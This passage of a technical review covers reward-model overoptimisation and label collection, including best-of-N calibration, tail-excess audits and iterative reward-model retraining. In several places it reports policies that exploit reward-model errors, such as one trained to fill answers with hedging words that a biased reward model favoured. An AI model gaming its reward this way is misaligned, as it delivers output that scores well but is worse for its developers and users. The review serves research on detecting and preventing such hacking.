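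As α approaches 1, the weights become the exponential weights of a softened best-of-N. At α = 2 they rise only linearly with the score, as in inference-time pessimism, a cautious method. With λ = 0.1 and exponential weights, an output that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. The ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

The argument for this rule comes from an upper bound on the loss of true quality. When many outputs already score near the maximum, giving the highest ones steeply more weight adds little to the score and exposes the selection to the reward model's errors. Flatter weights are unlikely to pick out high-scoring outputs when these are rare.

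Hsu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, college mathematics and chemistry questions, and general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They used four reward models and up to 1,024 outputs per prompt. As N grew, Best-of-N and its softened version typically improved and then declined, while inference-time pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true quality than inference-time pessimism and avoided the decline. It beat all the alternatives in some settings and only matched the better of the two extremes in others.

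The tail estimates are noisy when N is small. At N = 16 the method uses the top four scores, so the standard error is about half the estimate. Even at N = 1,024 it is about 18% of the estimate. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples of fewer than 50 outputs and score distributions with several peaks. They also call the formula for α a heuristic, and its settings still need validation.

### The missing information in the scores

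Best-of-Tails needs no labels to calculate κ̂, but this is also its main weakness. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then κ = 1 whether the reward model ranks every output correctly or in exactly the reverse order. The method would select equally strongly in both cases, although strong selection is ideal when the ranking is correct and harmful when it is reversed.

Gui and colleagues give a general formula for outputs that are either good or bad:

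odds that an output with score s is good = overall odds × p₁(s)/p₀(s)

where p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of good and bad outputs. Unlabelled scores show only the mixture of the two. If half of all outputs are good, swapping p₁ and p₀ leaves the mixture exactly the same but turns every odds ratio upside down.

The shape of the scores also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a developer squares each score's distance from the maximum, the ranking stays the same, so best-of-N selects the same outputs, but κ doubles.

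Extreme value theory covers pairs of variables, such as score and quality. One measure of how they behave together in the tail is the probability that an output is in the top fraction for quality given that it is in the top fraction for score, as that fraction shrinks to zero. But Engelke and colleagues note that no simple family of distributions covers every way two variables can behave together in the tail. Estimating this measure also requires quality labels.

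Labeling bad outputs can make the shape of the score distribution more useful. Gui and colleagues propose plotting the logarithm of the share of bad outputs that score above each level. If errors are independent of quality, a curve that keeps getting steeper suggests Gaussian-like errors, a straight line suggests that best-of-N quality will plateau, and a curve that flattens out suggests that best-of-N quality will eventually decline. They didn't try this on their public data because 32 answers per prompt were too few.

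### An audit of 65 reward model and task pairs

Gui and colleagues instead measured the quality of the highest-scoring outputs directly. Their tail-excess statistic is the average true quality of those outputs minus the average true quality of all outputs to the same prompts. A negative tail excess means that the top-scoring outputs are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. RETA uses the ratio of the same two averages rather than their difference.

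They calculated it for the 13 reward models and five tasks described earlier, using the top four of 32 answers to each prompt. To test whether the statistic could guide a decision, they split the prompts for each of the 65 pairs into two halves:

1. On the calibration half, calculate the tail excess.
2. If it is negative, cap N at whichever value between 1 and 32 gives the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise, keep N = 32.
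3. Measure the effect of this choice on the test half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The split is needed because the N that performs best on a set of answers looks better on that set than it really is. If the cap still helps on new prompts, its benefit is not just due to chance.

The table shows results for the six pairs with a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+ Python problems. Gains are relative to best-of-32 on held-out prompts.

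| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Gain from cap (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
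| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |

After a correction for the number of tests, the gains for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer statistically significant. For four of the six reward models, the best N was 1, which means not using the reward model at all. A softened best-of-N, also tuned on the calibration half, had almost the same average gain across the six pairs (9.2 points for both).

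Gui and colleagues then asked which measurement best predicts where a cap will help. In nine of 130 cases, eight of them on MBPP+, a cap chosen on one half gave a statistically supported gain on the other half. The AUC below is the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk score to a random one of these nine cases than to a random one of the other 121.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
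| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low pairwise accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores, without labels | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess predicted the gains very well, but pairwise accuracy did about as well. The failing reward models were generally bad at ranking programs, so this audit couldn't distinguish a defect at the top from poor ranking everywhere. In the team's simulations, by contrast, a reward model with 83% accuracy still led to a decline. The nine cases also come mostly from the same set of programs, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent failures.

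The spread of the scores was useless as a predictor, which fits the argument that you can't tell from unlabelled scores whether high-scoring outputs are good. The researchers couldn't run Best-of-Tails on the public scores because these had no known maximum, so this was not a test of that method.

The audit relied on automatic checks of roughly 16,000 answers per task, far more than most developers could label by hand, but detecting a large defect takes far fewer labels. If success rates are near 50% and labels are independent, about 80 labels on top-scoring programs and 80 on random ones would put Starling-7B's tail excess two standard errors below zero. The same test for Eurus-7B would take about 10,000 of each. Eurus-7B's tail excess also understates the problem, because it is measured on the top four of 32 answers, while best-of-32 uses only the top one.

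Once a developer has labels across the score range, they can choose N more finely. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which looks for the N that solves

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1 and Q(u) as the calibration curve. The left side is the slope of V(N), so the solution is a point where a further increase in N neither helps nor hurts. The method needs true-quality scores for a one-time calibration, which might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every output.

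### Beyond the largest pool

Labels on the top of a pool support conclusions about best-of-N sampling only up to a certain N. Suppose a developer labels 100 outputs from the top 1% and finds them all good. With 95% confidence, at most about 3% of the top 1% is bad, which is 0.03% of all outputs. If that many are bad and they have the highest scores, best-of-N would select a bad output 3% of the time at N = 100, 26% at N = 1,000 and 95% at N = 10,000.

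Larger pools shift this limit but do not remove it. By the earlier bound on invisible tails, halving the share of wrongly scored outputs roughly doubles the range of N over which their effect can stay hidden. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extrapolate a rising quality curve beyond the size of the pool.

Other researchers have successfully extrapolated to rare events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each of several hundred prompts would produce an unwanted behaviour. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, after a logarithmic transformation, and used it to predict the highest probability among many more prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language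 Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but it tested only forecasts from 30% of 7,725 prompts to the other 70%.

These forecasts use measurements of the unwanted behaviour itself. The same technique applied to proxy scores could predict the winning score at N = 10,000, but not the winning output's quality. Predicting quality would require assuming that the relationship between score and quality stays the same beyond the labelled outputs, and under overoptimisation it doesn't. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

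The matching assumption fails for outputs under reinforcement learning, because the trained policy can write outputs that are missing from any pool drawn before training. To audit the reward model during training, the developer has to draw a new pool from the current policy, score it and label the highest-scoring outputs.

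## What a label teaches at different quality levels

Developers use labels to find a reward model's defects and also to train the next reward model. For training, they have to choose which outputs to pair. A pair's absolute quality (how good its outputs are) is easy to confuse with its quality gap (how much better one output is than the other). Two excellent essays have high absolute quality and usually a small gap, while an excellent essay and a mediocre one have a large gap.

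Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the quality gap between two outputs affects the label. Their absolute quality still matters because it determines which outputs the reward model learns about.

Excellent outputs tend to be close in quality. If true quality follows a bell curve, two random outputs differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but two outputs from the best tenth differ by only 0.44. An output from the best tenth is on average 1.75 standard deviations better than a random one. Advice to "label the top" can therefore lead a developer to buy pairs with very small gaps, if both outputs come from the top, or very large ones, if a top output is paired with a random one.

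### Votes needed to order a pair

Suppose that many people vote on the same pair, and each prefers the better output with probability p. The order is settled at the 95% level, using the normal approximation, after about

n = 1.96² · ¼ / (p − ½)²

votes, provided that the vote share comes out at p. Because the share falls short of p about half the time, a developer who wants an 80% chance of settling the order needs roughly twice as many votes.

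| Score gap | Better output wins | Votes to settle the order | Standard error of the gap after 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 387 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 64 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 18 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 4 | 0.75 |

The approximation is crude in the last two rows, since an exact test needs at least six votes even if all of them agree. If one standard deviation of quality equals one point of score, a typical pair of outputs from the best tenth takes 82 votes, a typical random pair takes 15, and an output from the best tenth paired with a random one takes 8.

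The last column shows the opposite trend, because each vote on a close pair gives more information about the *size* of the gap. The error in the estimated gap is 1/√(n · p(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is 50%. Widening a gap from 0 to 1 raises the better output's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, which is much easier to detect than the rise from 98.2% to 99.3% when a gap widens from 4 to 5. After 100 votes on a pair with a gap of 0.2, a developer knows the gap quite precisely, but the error is as large as the gap, so the order remains in doubt.

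Settling the order of a close pair is often a poor use of votes. Choosing the wrong output loses 0.2 points in the first row and a full point in the third, where the order takes about a twentieth as many votes to settle. Small gaps matter more under strong optimisation with a KL penalty, because the policy's probabilities depend on the size of each gap. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies an output's probability relative to its rival by about seven.

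Reward models are usually trained on one vote for each of many pairs, rather than hundreds of votes on one pair, and they learn what the pairs have in common. If the two outputs in each of 387 pairs differ by 0.2 points because one has a clearer opening paragraph, a single vote per pair can teach the model to score clear openings higher. The model learns any bias that the judges share in the same way.

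### Reward models trained on large gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for large gaps of similar size. Their starting point is that most datasets contain one vote per pair. The training loss treats that vote as certain, even if a second judge might well have disagreed. They compare this loss with the one that would result from weighting both possible verdicts by their probabilities, and derive a mean squared error of

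[Var(p) + (1 − average p)²] · average of (score gap)²

The first factor shrinks when judges agree more and when their agreement is equally strong on every pair.

The derivation multiplies the two averages as if they were independent, but p depends on the score gap. Without that step, a pair contributes (1 − p)² · (score gap)², which is zero for a gap of zero, largest for a gap of about 1.3, and small again for large gaps. This formula therefore supports avoiding moderate gaps more than avoiding the smallest ones, and the case for large gaps depends on the experiments.

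Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They ranked all the pairs by the difference between the scores this model gave the two answers, then trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest differences. They then optimised a policy against the new model, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table shows the best win rate for each kind of subset among the sizes tested.

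| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Large-gap subset (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (60%) |

The large-gap subsets gave the best results in all four rows. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since discarding 40% of the pairs at random appeared to improve Mistral by 4.5 points. Filtering hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs. Results generally got worse once the researchers kept less than 50% to 60% of the data. They attribute this to the reward model learning too simple a preference. When they kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, accuracy fell below 50%, so many of those labels may have been wrong.

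This filter uses the gap in proxy score, which can differ greatly from the gap in quality. In Gans's three-output example, the hack and the good answer have almost the same score, although the hack is much worse. A filter for large score gaps would discard this pair, even though it is the most useful comparison for training the reward model. The experiments measured only the final win rate, so they do not show whether filtering made the reward models easier to hack.

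### Policies trained directly on preferences

Most other studies of quality gaps train policies with DPO instead of training a reward model. Training on a DPO pair teaches the policy a preference and also changes how often it writes those two outputs. A reward model only has to score outputs, so these results may not apply to it.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI-rated answers, into three groups by the difference between their ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each group, and performance was worse for groups with smaller differences. About half of the pairs in the full dataset differ by less than one rating point.

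One method sorts the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest and applies DPO to most of them. For the closest pairs, it then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and ignores the other. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the full method had a win rate of 36.7%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it did worse than ordinary DPO, with 16.6% against 20.4%. Compared with discarding the closest pairs, the imitation stage raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 without lowering the uncorrected rate much. The preferred answer in a close pair can therefore be a useful example even if the label carries little information, but a reward model cannot learn from imitation in this way.

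Pang and colleagues also tested absolute quality separately from the gap. They selected 2,000 pairs of highly rated answers and 2,000 pairs of poorly rated ones, where both answers in each pair had the same rating. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Before DPO | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

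The researchers concluded that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than that of the quality gap between the two answers in a pair. But the differences for the two policies have opposite signs, and neither is clearly larger than chance would produce. Because the answers in each pair had equal ratings, the choice of a "preferred" answer was also close to arbitrary. The test therefore doesn't show whether a pair with a real gap teaches more when its outputs are better.

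Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the quality of both outputs in a pair. They generated 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These made 21 possible pairings, and training four models on each pairing gave 84 policies.

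In most cases, the best pairing took the preferred answer from two standard deviations above the average and the rejected answer from two below. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, its length-corrected win rate was 48.2%, about three points higher than that of the usual pairing of the best answer with the worst. Moving the rejected answer up to one standard deviation above the average cut the win rate to 34.6%. With the rejected answer kept at two standard deviations below, better preferred answers produced better policies. But better preferred answers also widen the gap within each pair, so this comparison can't separate the effect of absolute quality from the effect of the gap.

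Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss but weaker policies than a smaller gap did, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The very worst answers may be so easy to recognise that rejecting them teaches little. ArmoRM's scores determined which answers counted as best or worst, so a hack that ArmoRM scored highly would have counted as an excellent answer.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to include better outputs. A DPO step makes an output more probable if it wins more often than the current policy implies, and less probable if it wins less often. Outputs that never appear in the data get no direct update. In practice they can still change, because an update to one answer affects similar answers. The researchers confirmed this by training on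 a single pair.

They then analysed a simplified model with a numerical output and a known correct value. Replacing one of the two random outputs in each pair with the best of K strengthened the training signal, especially when the policy was far from the correct value. The signal was still stronger near the correct value, but the loss curved less sharply there, which can slow convergence. The benefit is therefore clearest early in training.

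The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model after replacing the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the highest-scoring answers from the starting model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A second round with fresh answers from that policy raised this to 58.6%, although the second policy also had more training. The researchers reported no signs of reward hacking. The gains are modest for a policy that learns directly from better text, and the study did not test whether the same outputs would improve a reward model.

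### Different scores for equally good outputs

Labels on close pairs can also be biased. Judges who must choose between two equally good outputs may consistently pick the longer or more cautious one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models learn such biases and that policies then exploit them.

They measure two properties of a reward model, treating any score difference up to a tolerance ε as a tie:

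- *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two unequal outputs scores more than ε higher.
- *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good outputs score within ε of each other.

A reward model with low specificity is called oversensitive. For example, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, got −18.8, higher than Farah. Most accuracy tests use only pairs with a definite winner, so they don't measure specificity.

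A reward model can be oversensitive even if it ranks every good output above every bad one. Suppose that good outputs score one point more than bad ones on average, and that each score also has an error spread evenly between −½ and ½. For a tolerance between 0 and 1,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 2ε − ε²

A larger tolerance ε lowers discriminative ability and raises specificity. Their average is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which peaks at 5/6 when ε = ⅔. At that tolerance, discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. Replacing each score above the midpoint with 1 and each score below it with 0 makes both measures perfect.

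The 5/6 limit depends on errors just large enough to fill the gap between the two groups. If they were half as large, a tolerance of ½ would make both measures perfect without changing the scores. The proof also assumes that error sizes are the same for good and bad outputs. The earlier simulations by Gui and colleagues show how much can go wrong when they differ.

Small differences in score can have large effects during reinforcement learning. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares several outputs to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 have the same effect as scores of 1, 2 and 3. Once a policy writes only good answers to a prompt, any remaining differences between their scores affect the updates as much as large differences would, whether or not they reflect quality.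 Oversensitivity is therefore a particular problem among high-quality outputs.

Viswanathan and colleagues showed this by planting a bias in their preference labels. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one had more words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the resulting reward model at first followed instructions better, but later it filled its answers with these words and became less accurate. When only 10% of the pairs were biased this way, accuracy still fell somewhat, but the policy overused the words less obviously.

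Their remedy is to group outputs whose scores are probably about the same and give every output in a group the same reward. To estimate how uncertain each score is, they run the reward model four times on each output while randomly switching off 2% of the model's units. In the planted-bias experiment, this limited the hedging and preserved accuracy.

They also tested four public reward models on RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers. Grouping raised specificity for all four and lowered discriminative ability. Skywork V1 lost little discriminative ability, falling from 99% to 97%, while its specificity rose from 42% to 53%. GRM's specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but its discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

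The team compared grouped and raw scores in 24 reinforcement learning settings with these four models, covering two mathematics tests and one instruction-following test. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 settings and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, average accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one training run collapsed. The researchers attribute this to a failure that also occurred with raw scores. All the runs used the same 8-billion-parameter model and GRPO.

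These results are a good reason not to force a choice between truly equal outputs, but a weaker reason to avoid close pairs in general. A valid proof and a proof with one subtle error may look equally good to a hurried judge, yet the reward model should learn the difference between them. Grouping doesn't help with this kind of error, because a hack that the reward model confidently puts among its best outputs gets the same reward as they do.

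### Noisy labels and unreliable judges

Random labeling mistakes increase the number of votes needed for every comparison. If judges flip a fraction e of their labels at random, the better output wins with probability e + (1 − 2e)p instead of p. Its lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so determining which output is better takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many votes. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, it takes four times as many votes, or 72 for a gap of 1 and about 1,550 for a gap of 0.2.

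Flipped labels also shrink large reward gaps. If a quarter of labels are flipped, even an output that every judge prefers wins only 75% of recorded votes, and Bradley-Terry training fits a reward gap of 1.1 to that win rate. The reward model then can't learn from direct comparisons whether a bad output is slightly worse or disastrous.

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 labels, with and without 25% label noise, and used each to select among 12,600 answers per prompt. In some of the noisy runs, true quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, the best setting was not to use the model. The noise was the same at every quality level, so these runs don't show the effect of noisier labels at the highest quality levels.

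Fairly direct evidence shows that judges are less reliable on close pairs. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge each of 512 pairs 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for over half, and it agreed with the dataset's label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the label less than 50% of the time.

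There is less evidence about strong outputs. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a finding by Thonet and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to rate answers on a ten-point scale and compared its ratings with human ones. The ratings distinguished only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. GPT-4 could identify a bad answer, but it didn't reliably separate an adequate answer from an excellent one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer judges may do better.

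*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can be biased when a judge is more accurate on some outputs than on others. Its method can use separate error rates for different groups of outputs. A developer who uses a judge to label the best outputs would have to check it against trusted labels on those outputs, since a high overall agreement rate may come mostly from easy pairs.

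AI judges can replace at most half of the trusted labels needed to evaluate a model at least as accurate as they are. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for methods that use a few trusted labels to correct the bias in many AI verdicts. If a developer has 100 expert labels, adding any number of AI verdicts helps no more than adding another 100 expert labels would. The theorem concerns evaluation, but reward model training is likely to face the same shortage of trustworthy labels.

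None of these studies compares pairs of strong outputs with pairs of weak outputs that have the same quality gap, so they don't establish that strong outputs are inherently harder to judge. Small gaps alone could explain much of the difficulty, and a developer can avoid them by comparing excellent outputs with clearly worse ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the pairs that best predicted PPO results also combined outputs from different quality levels.

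### Middling outputs and the speed of learning

At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the policy's outputs are middling. If the reward model gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the variance of the scores on the policy's own outputs the reward variance. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

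(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the initial policy. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, because a correct ranking can have very small differences between scores.

To test this, they used ArmoRM as the source of true quality and Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of labels. Some pairs were on-policy, with both outputs written by Pythia. The rest were off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from other models, many of them stronger than Pythia.

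| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The researchers also made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11, and the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Across the six models, the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with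 a correlation of 0.94.

Some of the trained reward models briefly worked better than ArmoRM, whose scores defined true quality. With longer training, they lost this advantage, and true quality levelled off earlier or declined. Some reward models were accurate on UltraFeedback, which contains better answers from other models, but not on the outputs of Pythia, the policy being trained. These reward models worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

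Some labels on the policy's current outputs are therefore necessary, but the table suggests that not all labels need to be on them. Going from 100% to 75% on-policy prompts lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on Pythia's outputs and raised it by 10 points on UltraFeedback.

The argument applies to reinforcement learning but not to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for best-of-N, however small the differences between scores. Viswanathan and colleagues add that variance in scores helps the policy learn when it separates good outputs from bad ones, but gives the policy something to exploit when it separates equally good outputs. A comparison between a middling output and a poor one can supply the useful kind of variance.

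### Outputs with too few labels

A reward model can also go wrong on outputs that the labels hardly cover. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two ways in which this harms policies trained directly on preferences:

- *Type I:* a bad output with few labels looks better than it is, and the policy learns to produce it.
- *Type II:* a good output with few labels looks worse than it is, and the policy stops producing it.

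A single unlucky label can cause either. A bad output that is one point worse than a good one wins 27% of comparisons. If it appears in only one pair and happens to win, nothing in the data contradicts the result. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed an example with three possible outputs, true quality between 0 and 1, and plenty of labels on the best output. DPO and several related methods still had at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the achievable quality. This held for every dataset size from two pairs up, even with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

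The second example starts from a policy that is already optimal. The policy's most valuable output has few labels, and an unlucky label makes that output look bad. Training then lowers average quality by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Poor coverage is therefore a reason to label excellent outputs as well as low and middling ones.

Both proofs concern a few outputs that don't resemble one another. A reward model can generalise from similar outputs, so one unlucky label on ordinary text should do less damage than in the proofs. An unusual hack that resembles nothing else in the data is closer to the cases in the proofs.

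A few labels on each kind of clearly bad output are enough to mark it as bad, which can protect against Type I errors, provided that the judge can see what is wrong with it. When two outputs differ by four points, the chance that a single vote favours the worse one is under 2%. When they differ by one point, the chance that most votes favour the worse one is 27% with one vote, 18% with three and 7% with nine. Repeated votes are more useful on outputs that look good but may not be.

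## Obtaining examples near the frontier

To label outputs near the frontier, a developer first has to obtain some. An output that the reference policy produces once in 1,000 attempts takes about 1,000 generations to obtain, and a one-in-a-million output takes about a million.

Working in stages takes much less compute. Suppose each round could teach the policy to write only outputs from the top sixteenth of its previous score range. After five rounds, its outputs would all come from the top 1/16⁵ of the original range, or about the top millionth. Generating 16 outputs per prompt in each round takes 80 generations per prompt instead of about a million, plus the compute for training. But the outputs are ranked by proxy score, so without new labels each round would also concentrate the reward model's errors.

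The frontier also moves, because each training round changes what the policy writes. *EvoRS* (2026) warns that high accuracy on a fixed set of outputs doesn't guarantee a useful reward later in training, and that fixed grading criteria can miss new kinds of response. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of examples, and the sources differ in cost and in which outputs they miss.

| Source | Cost of examples | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
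|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N winners from the current policy | N outputs to generate and score for each example | Overrated outputs that the policy already writes about once in N attempts | Much rarer hacks; excellent outputs with low scores |
| A partly optimised policy | A training run, then one generation each | Overrated outputs that the policy has learned to write | Hacks it hasn't found yet; excellent outputs it never learned to write |
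| A stronger model | One generation each, from a model that may be expensive | Excellent outputs that the reward model underrates | Hacks peculiar to the policy |
| Adversarial search | A training run for a separate model | Overrated outputs that a second reward model scores low | Errors that both reward models share |

### Repeated collection at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues used the first two sources in turn. They first collected comparisons between outputs of their initial assistant, a model with 52 billion parameters. They then trained a reward model on those labels and used it to select the outputs shown to crowdworkers by best-of-N, usually with N = 16. Generating so many outputs slowed the conversations, and the company raised the workers' pay to compensate.

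Because the reward models were less reliable at high scores, the researchers trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its outputs, added these to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. The table shows the number of helpfulness comparisons from each of the three stages and how accurately the final reward model, trained on data from all three, predicted held-out labels.

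| Source of outputs | Comparisons | Accuracy of final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N winners | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

The later outputs also had higher scores, so the method supplied examples from the sparse part of the range. Accuracy was still lowest there after the new labels. The policies had the fewest labels, and better outputs are also harder to tell apart. Either could explain the low accuracy, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

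Bai and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison that comes close to directly testing where to put labels. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial assistant's outputs and another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so moving two-thirds of the labels to higher-scoring outputs helped.

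The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from best-of-N winners and how much from the trained policies. The two runs also used partly different prompts, and the researchers suspected that their crowdworkers' quality had improved during the project. They didn't test a reward model trained only on the highest-scoring outputs.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, so they can reveal fewer kinds of errors. To counter this, Bai and colleagues collected labels on outputs from several policies at once, using policies from different rounds and different points within a training run.

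### Four rounds with a gold judge

Wolf and colleagues simulated repeated collection. In each of four rounds, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter model, generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those pairs and used PPO to optimise a policy against it. In the main comparison, they reset the policy to its original state before each round of optimisation.

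With the first round's reward model, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive at high divergences, whichever of these sets of labels the reward model learned from:

- *All rounds:* all 4,000 pairs.
- *Sample:* 1,000 pairs drawn from all four rounds.
- *Latest round:* only the 1,000 newest pairs.

Using all the labels worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage probably comes from having more labels, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance.

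The other two options are more informative about how to allocate labels, because they prevented the collapse with no more labels than the first round used. The only difference was which policies had written the labelled outputs. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so labels on earlier policies' outputs were still useful.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores matched the gold scores best when the policy's outputs resembled the labelled ones. As the outputs became less similar, the two score distributions separated again, most quickly in the first round. Each round of labels therefore widened the range of outputs that the reward model scored reliably, but that range was still limited.

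Starting each round from the previous policy worked badly. Once that policy had overoptimised, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, despite the new labels. Averaging the policy's parameters with those of its starting point helped but didn't fix the worst runs. An overoptimised policy can therefore be a poor starting point for further training even when its outputs are good ones to label.

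*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) made the same two choices with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In each of three rounds, it retrained the preference model on all past labels and restarted the policy from its initial state. The resulting policy outperformed baselines trained offline. Wolf and colleagues used much smaller models, so their results are better evidence for the pattern than for the size of the gains or the number of rounds a large system would need.

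### Answers from a stronger model

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the policy to improve can get excellent answers from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, either the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two answers, and GPT-4.1 labelled the better one. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters on these labels, then trained the policy against it.

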